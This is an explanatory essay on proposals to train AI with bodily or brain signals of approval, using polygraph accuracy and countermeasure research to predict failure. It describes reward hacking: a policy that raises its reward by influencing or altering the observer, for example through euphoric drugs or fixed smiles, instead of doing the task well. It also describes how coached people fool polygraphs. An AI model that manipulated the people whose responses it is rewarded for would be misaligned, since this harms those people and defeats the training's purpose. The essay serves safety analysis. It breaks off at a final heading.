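# What polygraph countermeasure research predicts about training AI on bodily signals of approval

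## What is a physiological approval signal, and who wants to train AI on one?

A physiological approval signal is a measurement of a person's body or brain that someone treats as a sign of approval for what a system did. Suppose a person wearing two small electrodes on the fingers asks a chatbot about a sore knee. A couple of seconds after the answer appears, the skin under the electrodes conducts electricity slightly better than before. A program compares this reading with a baseline taken just before the answer and turns the difference into a number. If the number is high, the training software adjusts the chatbot to make similar answers more likely. The person has not pressed a thumbs-up button and may not have formed an opinion yet.

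A few researchers and companies want to train AI systems in roughly this way, using sweat, pulse or (more often) brain waves. Their main reason is that people can misreport what they think but cannot easily control how their bodies respond. Polygraph examiners, who record a suspect's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning, have relied on a similar assumption for about a century. Psychologists have tested it for decades by asking volunteers to use countermeasures, meaning anything an examinee does deliberately to change the readings. Those experiments are relevant to AI training because a system rewarded for someone's bodily response can, in principle, earn more reward either by doing its task better or by influencing the person directly.

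### From a reading to a reward

The chatbot in the example learns by reinforcement learning. A system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes slightly so that whatever preceded high rewards becomes more frequent. The rule it uses to choose outputs, usually a large neural network, is called the policy. The designer, the person or organisation that set up the training, wants the task done well, but training shapes the policy through the reward, not through the designer's intentions. If something the designer never had in mind leads to high rewards, the policy drifts towards it.

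Training of this sort needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements. *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, a post by the German neuroscience start-up Zander Labs, describes the standard method for chatbots. People grade a sample of the chatbot's texts, with numbers or simply as good or bad. Developers train a reward model on those grades and use its scores as rewards for the chatbot. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same method works with bodily readings. Developers record some people's responses, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions in place of the observer, the person who watches the system and whose body supplies the readings.

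By then the reward is three steps removed from good advice about knees. Approval stands in for good advice, skin conductance for approval, and predicted skin conductance for measured skin conductance. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants, and each can work in ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones.

### What the sensors pick up

Several of the signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and gut without deliberate effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or danger, and its parasympathetic branch calms it for rest and digestion. Brain waves come from the brain itself, and facial muscles can move both involuntarily and at will.

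| Signal | Usual sensor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the fingers or palm | How well the skin carries a tiny current, which rises when sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands |
| Heart rate | Electrodes on the chest, or a light sensor | Beats per minute, which depend on both autonomic branches |
| Pulse amplitude | Light sensor on a fingertip | The size of each pulse of blood, which shrinks when small arteries narrow |
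| Facial muscle activity | Electrodes on the cheek and brow | Electrical activity in the muscles that smile and frown, including activity too faint to see |
| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp | Small voltages from large groups of nerve cells near the brain's surface |

A skin conductance response is a brief rise in skin conductance after an event. In EEG, researchers look for waves that follow an event at a regular delay. The P300 appears about 300 milliseconds or more after something rare or meaningful. An error-related potential follows a mistake or an unexpected outcome, so it is closer to a sign of disapproval than of approval. Some groups instead track blood oxygen in the brain. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) does this by shining light through the skull, but it only reaches the outer brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole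 brain but needs a scanner.

These signals are involuntary to different degrees. People pose smiles every day, and anyone can change their pulse by climbing the stairs. People can't directly control their sweat glands, but a frightening thought will activate them. None of these signals shows what caused it, either. A slammed door produces a skin conductance response as readily as a welcome answer does.

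### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The idea of rewarding a machine according to human reactions is at least twenty-five years old. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how people could live safely with machines much cleverer than themselves. He distrusted fixed laws of conduct because a clever enough machine would look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He wanted engineers to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to build that recogniser into more powerful machines as their source of reward. The powerful machines would also learn to predict human happiness so that they could plan for it. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain reward from the deaths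 of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the scheme on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy the recogniser, as would enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with the right expressions, and that the scheme would appear to work until the machine had the power to produce such things. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that this described a reflex, not an intelligence. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward for him, but it had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

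Three years later Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a draft book chapter, asking whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario self-contradictory, since it supposes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In a June 2006 message, Hibbard added that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than people do. He also pointed to a 2004 redesign in which the recogniser would keep learning and take corrections from the people it currently recognised.

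Yudkowsky replied the next day that being able to tell two things apart is different from being rewarded for doing so. The recogniser is part of the machine, not an instruction for it to interpret and hand back if it looks wrong. During training the machine cannot make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for making them, and once it can, correction comes too late. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

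Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* quantifies the problem of learning from examples. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 raised to that power ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". Any set of training pictures is consistent with a vast number of these sortings, most of which no designer would want. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network sorted its pictures perfectly, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days. Yudkowsky then argues that even if Hibbard had a recogniser that agreed with its maker about every facial expression, the machine could still fix real faces into permanent smiles.

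Hibbard is right on the narrow point about smileys, since a good recogniser can learn to reject them. He had no comparable answer to the drug or the fixed smile, where the recogniser makes no mistake but the happiness is missing. His world-model argument assumes the point in dispute, that a machine which understands what makes people happy will pursue that instead of the expression that earns the reward. Hibbard (2014) eventually conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the 2001 proposal might lead machines to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness".

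Under the old scheme, the machine scores a possible future by how the people in that future would value it, so it can raise the score by changing the people. Hibbard's repair is to score the future using a model of the values people hold *now*, so that changing their values later doesn't raise the score. A live sensor can't work this way because it reads the observer after the machine has already acted on them.

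Measuring approval with electrodes instead of reading it from faces changes the argument a little. A sensor on a known person's hand rules out the mannequin, which has no sweat glands. The drug would still work, and so would any milder way of producing the bodily response without pleasing the person.

### Who proposes it now

The fullest recent case comes from Maël Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne. Donoso starts from the observation that everything people write, say or click begins as brain activity, and that most of the activity never reaches the page. A rating of four stars leaves out how confident the rater was, what they nearly chose, and how much effort the choice took. Brain recordings might recover some of this. For chatbots and similar systems Donoso therefore proposes "reinforcement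 learning from human brain", which adds a brain term to the usual objective:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The user's request is x, the system's output is y, and π is the policy, whose adjustable settings are θ. E is the average over many requests and outputs. The ordinary reward model, r, is trained on preferences that people expressed. B is a single number derived from activity in brain regions that track value, and α sets its weight. The last term penalizes the policy for differing from an earlier version of itself, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes J.

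In a made-up example, the reward model gives two answers 0.6 and 0.5, while the brain term gives them 0.2 and 0.6. With α at 0.5, and leaving out the last term, the totals are 0.7 and 0.8. The brain term makes the second answer win, even though people would have rated it lower. If the brain reading caught something real that the ratings missed, this is the improvement Donoso hopes for. If the second answer was merely more startling, training has favoured startling answers, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases.

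Donoso would let B be either measured directly or predicted by a trained model, because a policy in training produces far more outputs than anyone could read while wearing a headset. The brain term would complement ratings rather than replace them. Donoso also suggests adding eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, but acknowledges that brain recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that working back from an active region to a particular mental process is "not straightforward". The paper reports no experiment of its own.

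Another group of researchers proposed in 2026 to decode a listener's EEG while a language model talks to them, and to use the decoded mental states as reward. They describe this reward as continuous, involuntary and noisy. They hope that a model trained on it would keep its better manner with people who aren't wearing EEG headsets, but this is still a hypothesis, and the system is a prototype. They rightly list the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing among the ethical questions to examine, since rewarding a model for how a listener reacts could make it more empathic or more persuasive.

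Egra, a start-up in New York, uses "involuntary biosignals to create reward signals for advanced AI models", according to F4 Fund, a venture fund that profiles the company. Company Launch Tracker, a newsletter about new firms, dates Egra's first funding round, of $5.5 million, to 12 February 2026 (the job site Simplify gives the same sum but dates the round to March). In a job advertisement, *AI Researcher / Engineer / Intern*, one of the founders writes that the company trains models on biosignals, eye-tracking, pupil size, video of faces, the material people are reacting to and what they do afterwards, and that it wants AI to be "optimized for what it does to the human" who is using it. Someone worried about manipulation could describe the danger in nearly the same words. The founder also turns away applicants who mainly offer knowledge of EEG or neuroscience, on the view that models should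 discover the structure in the data themselves. That may well produce better predictions, but it makes it less likely that anyone at the company will know why a given output raises the reading.

Robotics firms have reached the trial stage. *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Dmytro Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a July 2026 TechCrunch report, describes a trial at a warehouse in San Leandro, California. Encord, which supplies training data for robots, had a worker pull blocks from a Jenga tower while wearing a headset with a camera and brain-wave sensors. Zander Labs built the headset to detect states such as error, intention and surprise. Encord plans to assemble a first dataset with brain-wave labels, test it on its customers' models, and see whether the models improve before deciding whether to expand.

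In the Encord trial, unlike the knee example, the worker in the headset is doing the task, not watching a robot do it. The brain waves therefore annotate a human demonstration, and no policy is yet earning reward from an observer. BrainCo, another brain-interface company, has a similar plan for robots, which eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* covers. Its EEG readings are meant to capture what the operator intends, not approval. Microsoft's patent application *Physiological feedback for predictive models* (2025) is closer to the original idea. It describes using biosignals such as gaze to evaluate a model's predictions.

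Demonstrated results are fewer and more modest, though the research is not new. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) surveyed work that uses brain signals as feedback for learning machines, and Donoso traces robot experiments with EEG error signals back to 2010. For language models, Harada and Oseki (2025) inferred preferences from the EEG of people who were only reading, and steered the sentiment of generated text about as well as with explicit feedback. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded 21 people as they compared answers from models that handle both images and text. The EEG carried some information about preference, but adding it to existing reward models did not beat the reward models alone. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used fNIRS recordings from 25 people to distinguish several levels of a machine's performance,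 and found that a decoder built on some people transfers poorly to others. So bodily signals hold usable information about what people think of a machine's work, at least on small tasks and before any policy has trained hard against them.

### The claim that involuntary signals are honest

Proponents reasonably complain that people who grade chatbot answers for hours get tired, give polite scores, or guess what the employer wants to see, and that a single score loses much of what they think. Bodily readings are continuous and require no extra effort from the rater. Donoso thinks EEG headsets would add only marginally to the cost of a rating session, and suggests using brain signs of confidence to give hesitant ratings less weight. This use seems the safest of those proposed, because the rater's stated judgement still decides which answer is better.

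Their strongest reason, though, concerns honesty. Donoso writes that some of the brain's valuation processes need no voluntary action or intent, and that this gives the readings "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack. Donoso's evidence includes work on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards even when people are not aware of having seen them.

The argument is that because the observer did not choose the response, it reflects what the observer values. If the observer did not choose it, then they did not deliberately produce it out of politeness or boredom, which is a real advantage over ratings. But concluding that approval produced it also requires specificity, meaning that the response has only one psychological cause, and surprise, effort or alarm may produce the same response. The inference also assumes that nobody else is trying to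 produce the response. That assumption is safe enough when a psychologist shows volunteers a fixed set of pictures, but not in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever increases the measured signal.

Polygraph research is the obvious source of evidence on what happens to such readings when somebody has a reason to change them. But the examinees in those studies change their own readings, using their muscles, breath and thoughts. A policy can change an observer's readings only through what it shows or does, which means words on a screen for a chatbot and the way it moves for a robot.

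## How accurate is a polygraph when nobody tries to beat it?

Polygraph tests give wrong results even when examinees don't try to alter their readings, and we need to know how often this happens before we can judge what countermeasures do. The machine usually records blood pressure as well as breathing, pulse and sweating. Examiners compare the person's responses to different questions and infer from the pattern whether the person lied or, in another kind of test, knows something about a crime. They don't claim that the machine measures lying itself. Most of the research concerns two tests based on different theories.

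### The comparison question test

The comparison question test, the most common polygraph test in criminal investigations, starts with an interview. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government by a National Research Council committee of scientists, treats the interview as part of the test. The examiner goes over the questions and tries to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. Often the examiner asks the examinee to lie about something trivial, then points out the lie on the chart. Some of these demonstrations involve tricking the examinee. The test depends on examinees worrying about being caught, so it is a problem if they think the machine is useless.

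The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks two kinds of question, usually about three of each. Relevant questions are about the offence, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" Comparison questions are about vaguer, smaller misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen something from work?" The examiner expects nearly everyone to deny these misdeeds and to feel uneasy doing so. In theory, an innocent person would feel little anxiety about the bank question and respond more strongly to the comparison questions. The robber would have more to fear from the bank question and respond more strongly to that.

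The examiner scores the difference between the responses to each pair of questions and adds up the scores. A total far enough in one direction means "deceptive", far enough in the other means "truthful", and anything in between is inconclusive. Comparing a person with themselves is sensible because some people sweat far more than others. An older technique used neutral questions for the comparison, such as whether today is Monday, but even an innocent person may respond more to a question about a robbery.

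The comparison questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. An innocent suspect still knows which question could lead to prison. In *The Polygraph*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, a speaker says a direct accusation of murder produces a strong reaction in guilty and innocent people alike. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group, or if others already believe they are guilty.

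### The concealed information test

The concealed information test doesn't depend on fear in the same way. Suppose a burglar stole a gold ring, and the police have kept this detail secret. The examiner presents earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet, one at a time. To an innocent person, none of the five stands out. The burglar recognises the ring, which triggers an orienting response, an automatic turning of attention towards something new or significant, with measurable changes in the body. Trying to hide the recognition may increase the difference between the burglar's response to the ring and to the other items. The examiner repeats the test with other details of the crime, because an innocent person will sometimes respond most to the right item by luck. If each question has six options, the chance of this is one in six for one question and one in 36 for two.

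A recent experiment shows how polygraph readings lead to a verdict. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 39 people, mostly students and staff at a university in Krakow, to be guilty or innocent of a mock crime. The guilty group put on a cap and gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, copied exam questions from the lecturer's email and hid the copy in a black bag, while the innocent group waited. Everyone then saw four sets of pictures while connected to a polygraph. Each set began with a picture that didn't count, to absorb the initial surprise, followed by four neutral pictures and one from the crime.

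A second examiner, who didn't know who was guilty, scored only skin conductance. The response to each picture was the largest rise within five seconds after it appeared. The crime picture earned two points if it produced the largest response in its set and one point if it produced the second largest. The examiner judged that a person recognised details of the crime if their total was at least five out of eight. The examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones.

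Two innocent people failed, which is about what chance would produce. If an innocent person's responses to the five pictures fall in random order, the chance of reaching five points is 63 in 625, or roughly 10 percent. The published accuracy of 88 percent also excludes five people whose recordings the examiner judged unusable, after seeing deep breathing and hand movements in some of them. Counting those five as errors lowers the accuracy to 30 of 39, or 77 percent. The samples are also small, so a result of 15 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate from about 64 to 98 percent.

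The volunteers in this experiment didn't have to lie during the polygraph test. They only repeated the name of each item aloud. The readings showed recognition, which indicated guilt because the test was arranged so that only the thieves had any reason to find one black bag more interesting than another container. The sensor alone can't distinguish recognition from surprise or alarm. Comparing responses with those to the neutral items makes this possible, but only if someone who doesn't know about the crime would find all the items equally interesting.

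Skin conductance after a chatbot's answer has no such control. A baseline from just before the answer corrects for how nervous the user already was, but it doesn't show whether the user found the answer helpful or alarming. Comparing responses to several answers of similar length and tone would help somewhat. But unlike the police, who know about the ring, the chatbot's designer doesn't know in advance which answer should stand out.

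The same requirement makes the concealed information test hard to use. Investigators need several details that the culprit noticed and nobody else has learned, and an employer screening staff for spies has no particular crime to ask about. Japan is the only country where police use it widely, with about 5,000 tests a year. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, put this at 0.6 percent of the 817,338 criminal acts investigated there in 2018. They also point out that nobody has established the test's accuracy in real cases.

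### The Council's figures

A strict examiner catches more liars but also fails more truthful people, so the National Research Council's committee needed a measure that didn't depend on how strict each examiner was. That measure, the accuracy index, is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught (hits) against the share of truthful people wrongly failed (false alarms) at every possible cut-off. An index of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The index equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so an index of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86 percent of verdicts are correct.

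The National Research Council extracted 52 datasets from the laboratory research, covering 3,099 examinations. A typical dataset had about 48 people. Most examinees were students, military trainees or other volunteers, and most of the studies used mock crimes. Only seven studies of real cases, with 582 tests in total, met the Council's minimum standards.

| Datasets | Number | Median accuracy index | Spread |
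|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory datasets | 52 | 0.86 | Middle half 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Comparison question tests | 37 | 0.85 | Middle half 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Concealed information tests | 13 | 0.88 | Middle half 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Field studies | 7 | 0.89 | Full range 0.71 to nearly 1.00 |

These results are far better than chance, and the committee thought that neither luck nor flaws in the studies could plausibly explain them. The slight advantage of the concealed information test was not statistically significant. Accuracy also varied widely between studies. Among those where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The committee found no explanation for this variation in sample size, study quality or source of funding. Later studies reported no higher accuracy than earlier ones.

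The committee thought that even the median overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations. It compared the polygraph with medical tests, which usually perform worse in ordinary clinics than in the studies that introduce them. Laboratory examinees all commit the same clear-cut offence and take the test soon afterwards, with well-maintained equipment and a skilled examiner. Real suspects vary much more, and their memories may have faded. Field studies have other biases. The examiner usually knows something about the case, which can affect the questioning and scoring, and researchers can use only cases where they later learned the truth.

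Higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy. A real thief has more to fear than a student pretending to be one, so the thief's responses should be larger, but an innocent person facing prison also has more to fear. The committee found only one laboratory study whose outcome mattered to the examinees' lives outside the test, and it was too small to settle the question.

All these figures, including the index of 0.86, describe people untrained in countermeasures, who either didn't try to change the readings or didn't know how. Most of the laboratory examinees had probably never taken a polygraph test before. The committee repeated in its main conclusion that the examinees were untrained, and warned separately that people can deliberately alter every reading the polygraph takes.

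### From a response back to its cause

Accuracy figures usually start from what is true and give the chance of a result. An investigator has the result and wants to know what is true. These are different probabilities, and Bayes' rule connects them:

P(guilty | fail) = P(fail | guilty) × P(guilty) / [ P(fail | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(fail | innocent) × P(innocent) ]

The vertical bar means "given". P(guilty) is the chance of guilt before the test, often called the base rate.

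Suppose money disappears from a safe that 20 employees could open, and exactly one of them took it. The employer uses a test that 90 percent of guilty people and 15 percent of innocent people fail. The employer tests one employee, who fails. Before the test, the odds that this person was the thief were 1 to 19. The thief is six times as likely to fail as an innocent employee (0.90 divided by 0.15), so the odds are now 6 to 19, a probability of 24 percent. If only two employees could have opened the safe, the same result would make the odds 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent.

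The six in this calculation measures the response's specificity. If innocent people never failed, a failure would prove guilt whatever the base rate. Polygraph responses fall well short of this. The National Research Council explains that the fear of being judged a liar affects the readings, but people can feel that fear while telling the truth, and anxiety about the test itself has similar effects.

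A bodily reward needs the same calculation, with "approves" in place of "guilty." A designer might find that a certain EEG pattern is six times as likely after answers people like as after answers they dislike. That ratio holds for the kinds of answers in the experiment, so if training makes the policy produce other kinds, the designer has to measure the ratio again.

When offenders are very rare, even a good test leaves an agency with bad options. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought a polygraph could achieve. The agency must choose between a cut-off that catches most of the spies and one that spares most of the loyal staff.

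| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 84.0% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 99.5% |

With the first cut-off, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the second, the test classifies 99.5 percent of people correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. An agency that trusted everybody without testing them would be right about 99.9 percent of them. A high percentage of correct classifications therefore means little when the target is rare. The same caution applies to an approval decoder that is right about most answers, if the answers that matter are unusual.

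The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. It said that if agencies did use the polygraph, a failed test should lead to further investigation and not directly to action against the employee. It accepted that screening might still deter spies and produce confessions, but said these benefits come from people's belief that the polygraph works.

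### The dispute since 2003

Researchers still disagree about how to read the evidence. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed studies published since the Council's report and concluded that the quality of the research had hardly improved. They think the comparison question test does better than chance, but that nobody knows its error rate. They accuse its supporters of misusing the Council's figures to claim at least 90 percent accuracy.

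Honts and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion two years later. They combined 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions, and 43 percent of the datasets had appeared too late for the Council to consider. Their main measure was the correlation between an examinee's true status and the verdict, counting inconclusive verdicts as halfway between truthful and deceptive. The correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91, although elsewhere in the paper they rejected such summary indexes. In 11 studies near the middle of the range, 86 percent of verdicts were correct, excluding inconclusive ones. The test was more accurate with guilty people than with innocent ones. By comparison, people judging lies without instruments are right about 54 percent of the time.

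Much of the disagreement is about how researchers find out who was lying. They know in a laboratory because they assigned the roles, but in the field they mostly rely on confessions, which the polygraph helps to produce. William Iacono published a thought experiment about this problem in 1991, and he and Gershon Ben-Shakhar returned to it in 2019. Suppose a detective has two suspects, one of them guilty, and "tests" each in turn by tossing a coin, stopping to interrogate the first one who fails. If that suspect is innocent, nobody confesses and the case stays open. If that suspect is guilty, there may be a confession. In the cases with confessions, every guilty suspect failed, and every innocent suspect who took the test passed, since otherwise the detective would have stopped there. A researcher who later collects only those cases will therefore find no errors in the coin's results.

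Honts and colleagues object that the critics treat a thought experiment as evidence. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, also responds to the thought experiment. The objection has some merit, because the coin example shows that a bias could exist but not how large it is in real cases. Honts and colleagues also cite two field studies that didn't rely on confessions in the usual way, but tested people in pairs and used an algorithm to work out who was lying. Their correlations, 0.72 and 0.80, were no lower than the average for field studies. The critics dispute that method too. In *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021), Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied to Avital Ginton, who developed it.

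The meta-analysis gives a correlation of 0.76 for field studies and 0.64 for experiments. Honts and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works better when people have more at stake. But confession bias would produce the same gap, and their data can't separate the two explanations because the datasets with real-world stakes were almost the same set as the field studies. Among the experiments alone, offering a reward raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.66, which was not statistically significant. The experimental figure is safer to rely on because the researchers knew who was guilty. It still indicates a useful test, though it doesn't measure how often the test fails in a particular police force.

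The two sides disagree less about how agencies use the test. Honts and colleagues describe court testimony that the FBI set its procedures to avoid missing guilty people, with almost no concern for failing innocent ones, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had earlier estimated that 83 percent of innocent people tested under this policy would then be interrogated. *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, takes a position between the two sides, concluding that physiological methods do better than unaided judgement but are much less accurate than proof beyond reasonable doubt requires.

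### New sensors and automatic scoring

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has asked for $30.3 million over five years to develop polygraph sensors that don't touch the examinee and software that scores the results, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress had not approved the request when the article appeared in September 2026. That month, the press reported that about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken polygraph tests during a search for leaks. Experts quoted by Stanciuc think that AI would add uncertainty to a test that is already weak. In October, Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the agency said its research doesn't include language models, facial expressions or voice analysis. The agency didn't comment on other software in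 its earlier plans, which looks for deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

Automatic scoring could make verdicts more consistent and might extract more information from each chart. But the Council's committee expected only modest gains from better technique, because the bodily responses themselves are ambiguous. If a frightened innocent person and a frightened thief produce the same chart, no scoring method can tell them apart.

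Training the software again raises the problem of finding out who lied. If developers train it on examiners' verdicts, it will learn to agree with examiners even when they are wrong. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a contribution to a dispute about errors in polygraph screening, argues that human review has the same problem, because a second examiner who disagrees with the first has shown a difference of opinion, not an error. A reward model that predicts an observer's skin conductance is limited in the same way. Its developers can check its predictions against the electrode readings, but they still need another way to find out what the observer thought of the answer.

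## How do people beat a polygraph, and how much practice does it take?

People beat a polygraph mostly by adding bodily responses at the right moments, not by staying calm. In laboratory experiments, about half of the guilty volunteers who had expert coaching passed the test. Guilty volunteers who improvised, or who had only read about the test, gained little or nothing. In one experiment, the benefit seemed to come from practice with feedback, in which people saw how their attempts had changed the readings. Reinforcement learning also gives an AI model feedback after every attempt. Most of the polygraph experiments are small, and they don't establish how much practice a person needs.

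### Why an extra response is enough

The verdict in a comparison question test depends on the difference between two responses, so an examinee can change it by altering either one. Suppose a thief's response to the relevant question scores 5 on an invented scale, and the response to the comparison question scores 3. The relevant response is larger by 2, which points to deception. If the thief raises the comparison response to 7 and leaves the other unchanged, the comparison response is larger by 2, which points to truthfulness, even though the thief lied and worried just as much as before and the sensors measured every response correctly.

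Honts (1982) explains in *The Effects of Simple Physical Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* that cruder tactics don't work as well. Someone who responds strongly to everything, or to nothing, leaves no difference to score, so the result is inconclusive and the police keep investigating. Lowering only the response to the relevant question would work in theory. The National Research Council mentions a widespread belief that people can't do this, but found no reports of anyone investigating whether that's true.

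Adding a response is easier because many different things can cause the same bodily changes. According to research that Honts reviewed, sudden pain lowers the skin's electrical resistance, raises heart rate and blood pressure, narrows small blood vessels and makes breathing shallower. Examiners read the same changes as signs of deception when they follow a relevant question. Tensing a muscle has some of these effects, and exciting thoughts may too. In the experiments, volunteers bit their tongues, pressed their toes against the floor or counted backwards by sevens.

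The concealed information test ought to be easier to beat. A burglar who responds as strongly to the necklace and the brooch as to the stolen ring no longer has a response that stands out, and neither does a burglar who responds to nothing. It is enough to remove the difference, whereas in a comparison question test the examinee has to reverse it. (A reward that subtracts a baseline is also a difference, and someone could raise it by lowering the baseline.)

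A sedative that flattened every response might therefore defeat a concealed information test. The National Research Council describes a small 1981 experiment in which the tranquilliser meprobamate made undergraduates harder to detect, at doses the examiner didn't notice. But William Iacono and colleagues gave the same dose in 1992, with a different mock crime, and found no effect. Diazepam and a beta-blocker had no effect either.

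### What coached volunteers achieved

Honts tested the extra-response method on 48 psychology students. Thirty-six stole a copy of an exam from an office, and the other 12 stole nothing. Of the 36, 12 had no training, 12 learned to bite their tongues during the comparison questions, and 12 learned to press their toes against the floor and tense their legs. An assistant explained how the test worked and coached each trainee until the technique looked right, but the trainees never saw how their bodies responded. They took the test about a week later, and passing it earned them two points of extra course credit.

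Only one of the 24 trained thieves passed, or one of 19 excluding the five who hadn't used the method as instructed. The scoring made it hard for anyone to pass, so this low rate isn't clear evidence that the method fails. Only four of the 12 innocent students passed, and 20 of the 48 results were inconclusive.

The training had a partial effect on the recordings. Among the untrained thieves, the pulse in the finger, a minor measure, shrank more after relevant questions than after comparison questions. Among the trained thieves, it shrank about equally after both. Their breathing changed in a similar way, but the effect was not statistically significant. The trainees were also supposed to relax during the relevant questions, but their breathing still became shallower when they heard them. Skin resistance, the inverse of skin conductance, was the measure that best separated guilty from innocent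 students, and it didn't change in the trainees' favour at all.

Countermeasures worked much better in later experiments by Honts, David Raskin of the University of Utah and their colleagues. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) describes the series, which includes mock-crime studies from 1985, 1987 and 1994. Research assistants gave guilty volunteers expert training in methods designed for the particular test, to imitate a hostile intelligence service preparing an agent for a security screening. The 1994 study had 120 participants, 80 of whom were guilty and learned either a physical or a mental method. About half of the 80 beat the test. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 39 to 61 percent.

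A success rate of one half would mean that passing the test does little to clear a suspect who might have had such coaching. In the earlier example, only two employees could open the safe, and 10 percent of guilty people and 85 percent of innocent people pass the test. If one employee passes, the probability that this person is the thief falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If coaching lets half of guilty people pass, it falls only to 37 percent.

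David Lykken, a psychologist and prominent critic of the polygraph, reported a more dramatic case from outside the laboratory, in which a correspondent trained prison inmates who then beat 23 of 27 tests. Honts points out that nobody has objectively verified this. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the inmates were guilty, since innocent ones should have passed anyway.

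### Results with the concealed information test

In 1996, Honts and three colleagues tried similar training against the concealed information test, also called the concealed knowledge test. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* describes their mock-crime experiment with 40 participants. Some of those who knew the details of the crime learned to press their toes to the floor or to count backwards by sevens. Both methods made the test less accurate, and the physical one had the larger effect.

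Eitan Elaad and Gershon Ben-Shakhar (1991) and Ben-Shakhar and Dolev (1996) found smaller effects when they tested mental countermeasures. The National Research Council describes these effects as relatively weak and says they came mainly through skin conductance. In Honts's earlier experiment with pain and muscle tension, the pulse changed but skin conductance did not. These results don't conflict, because the methods and tests were different. They suggest that a countermeasure can change one reading without changing another, so results from one sensor may not apply to the next.

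Two older studies show the risk of relying on one experiment. In 1962, Joseph Kubis asked people to hide which number they had picked. Examiners identified the number for about 75 percent of people who did nothing, but for only 10 to 20 percent of those who tensed their feet. Four years later, a researcher named More repeated the experiment exactly, and examiners identified the number 95 percent of the time in both groups.

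### From improvising to practising with feedback

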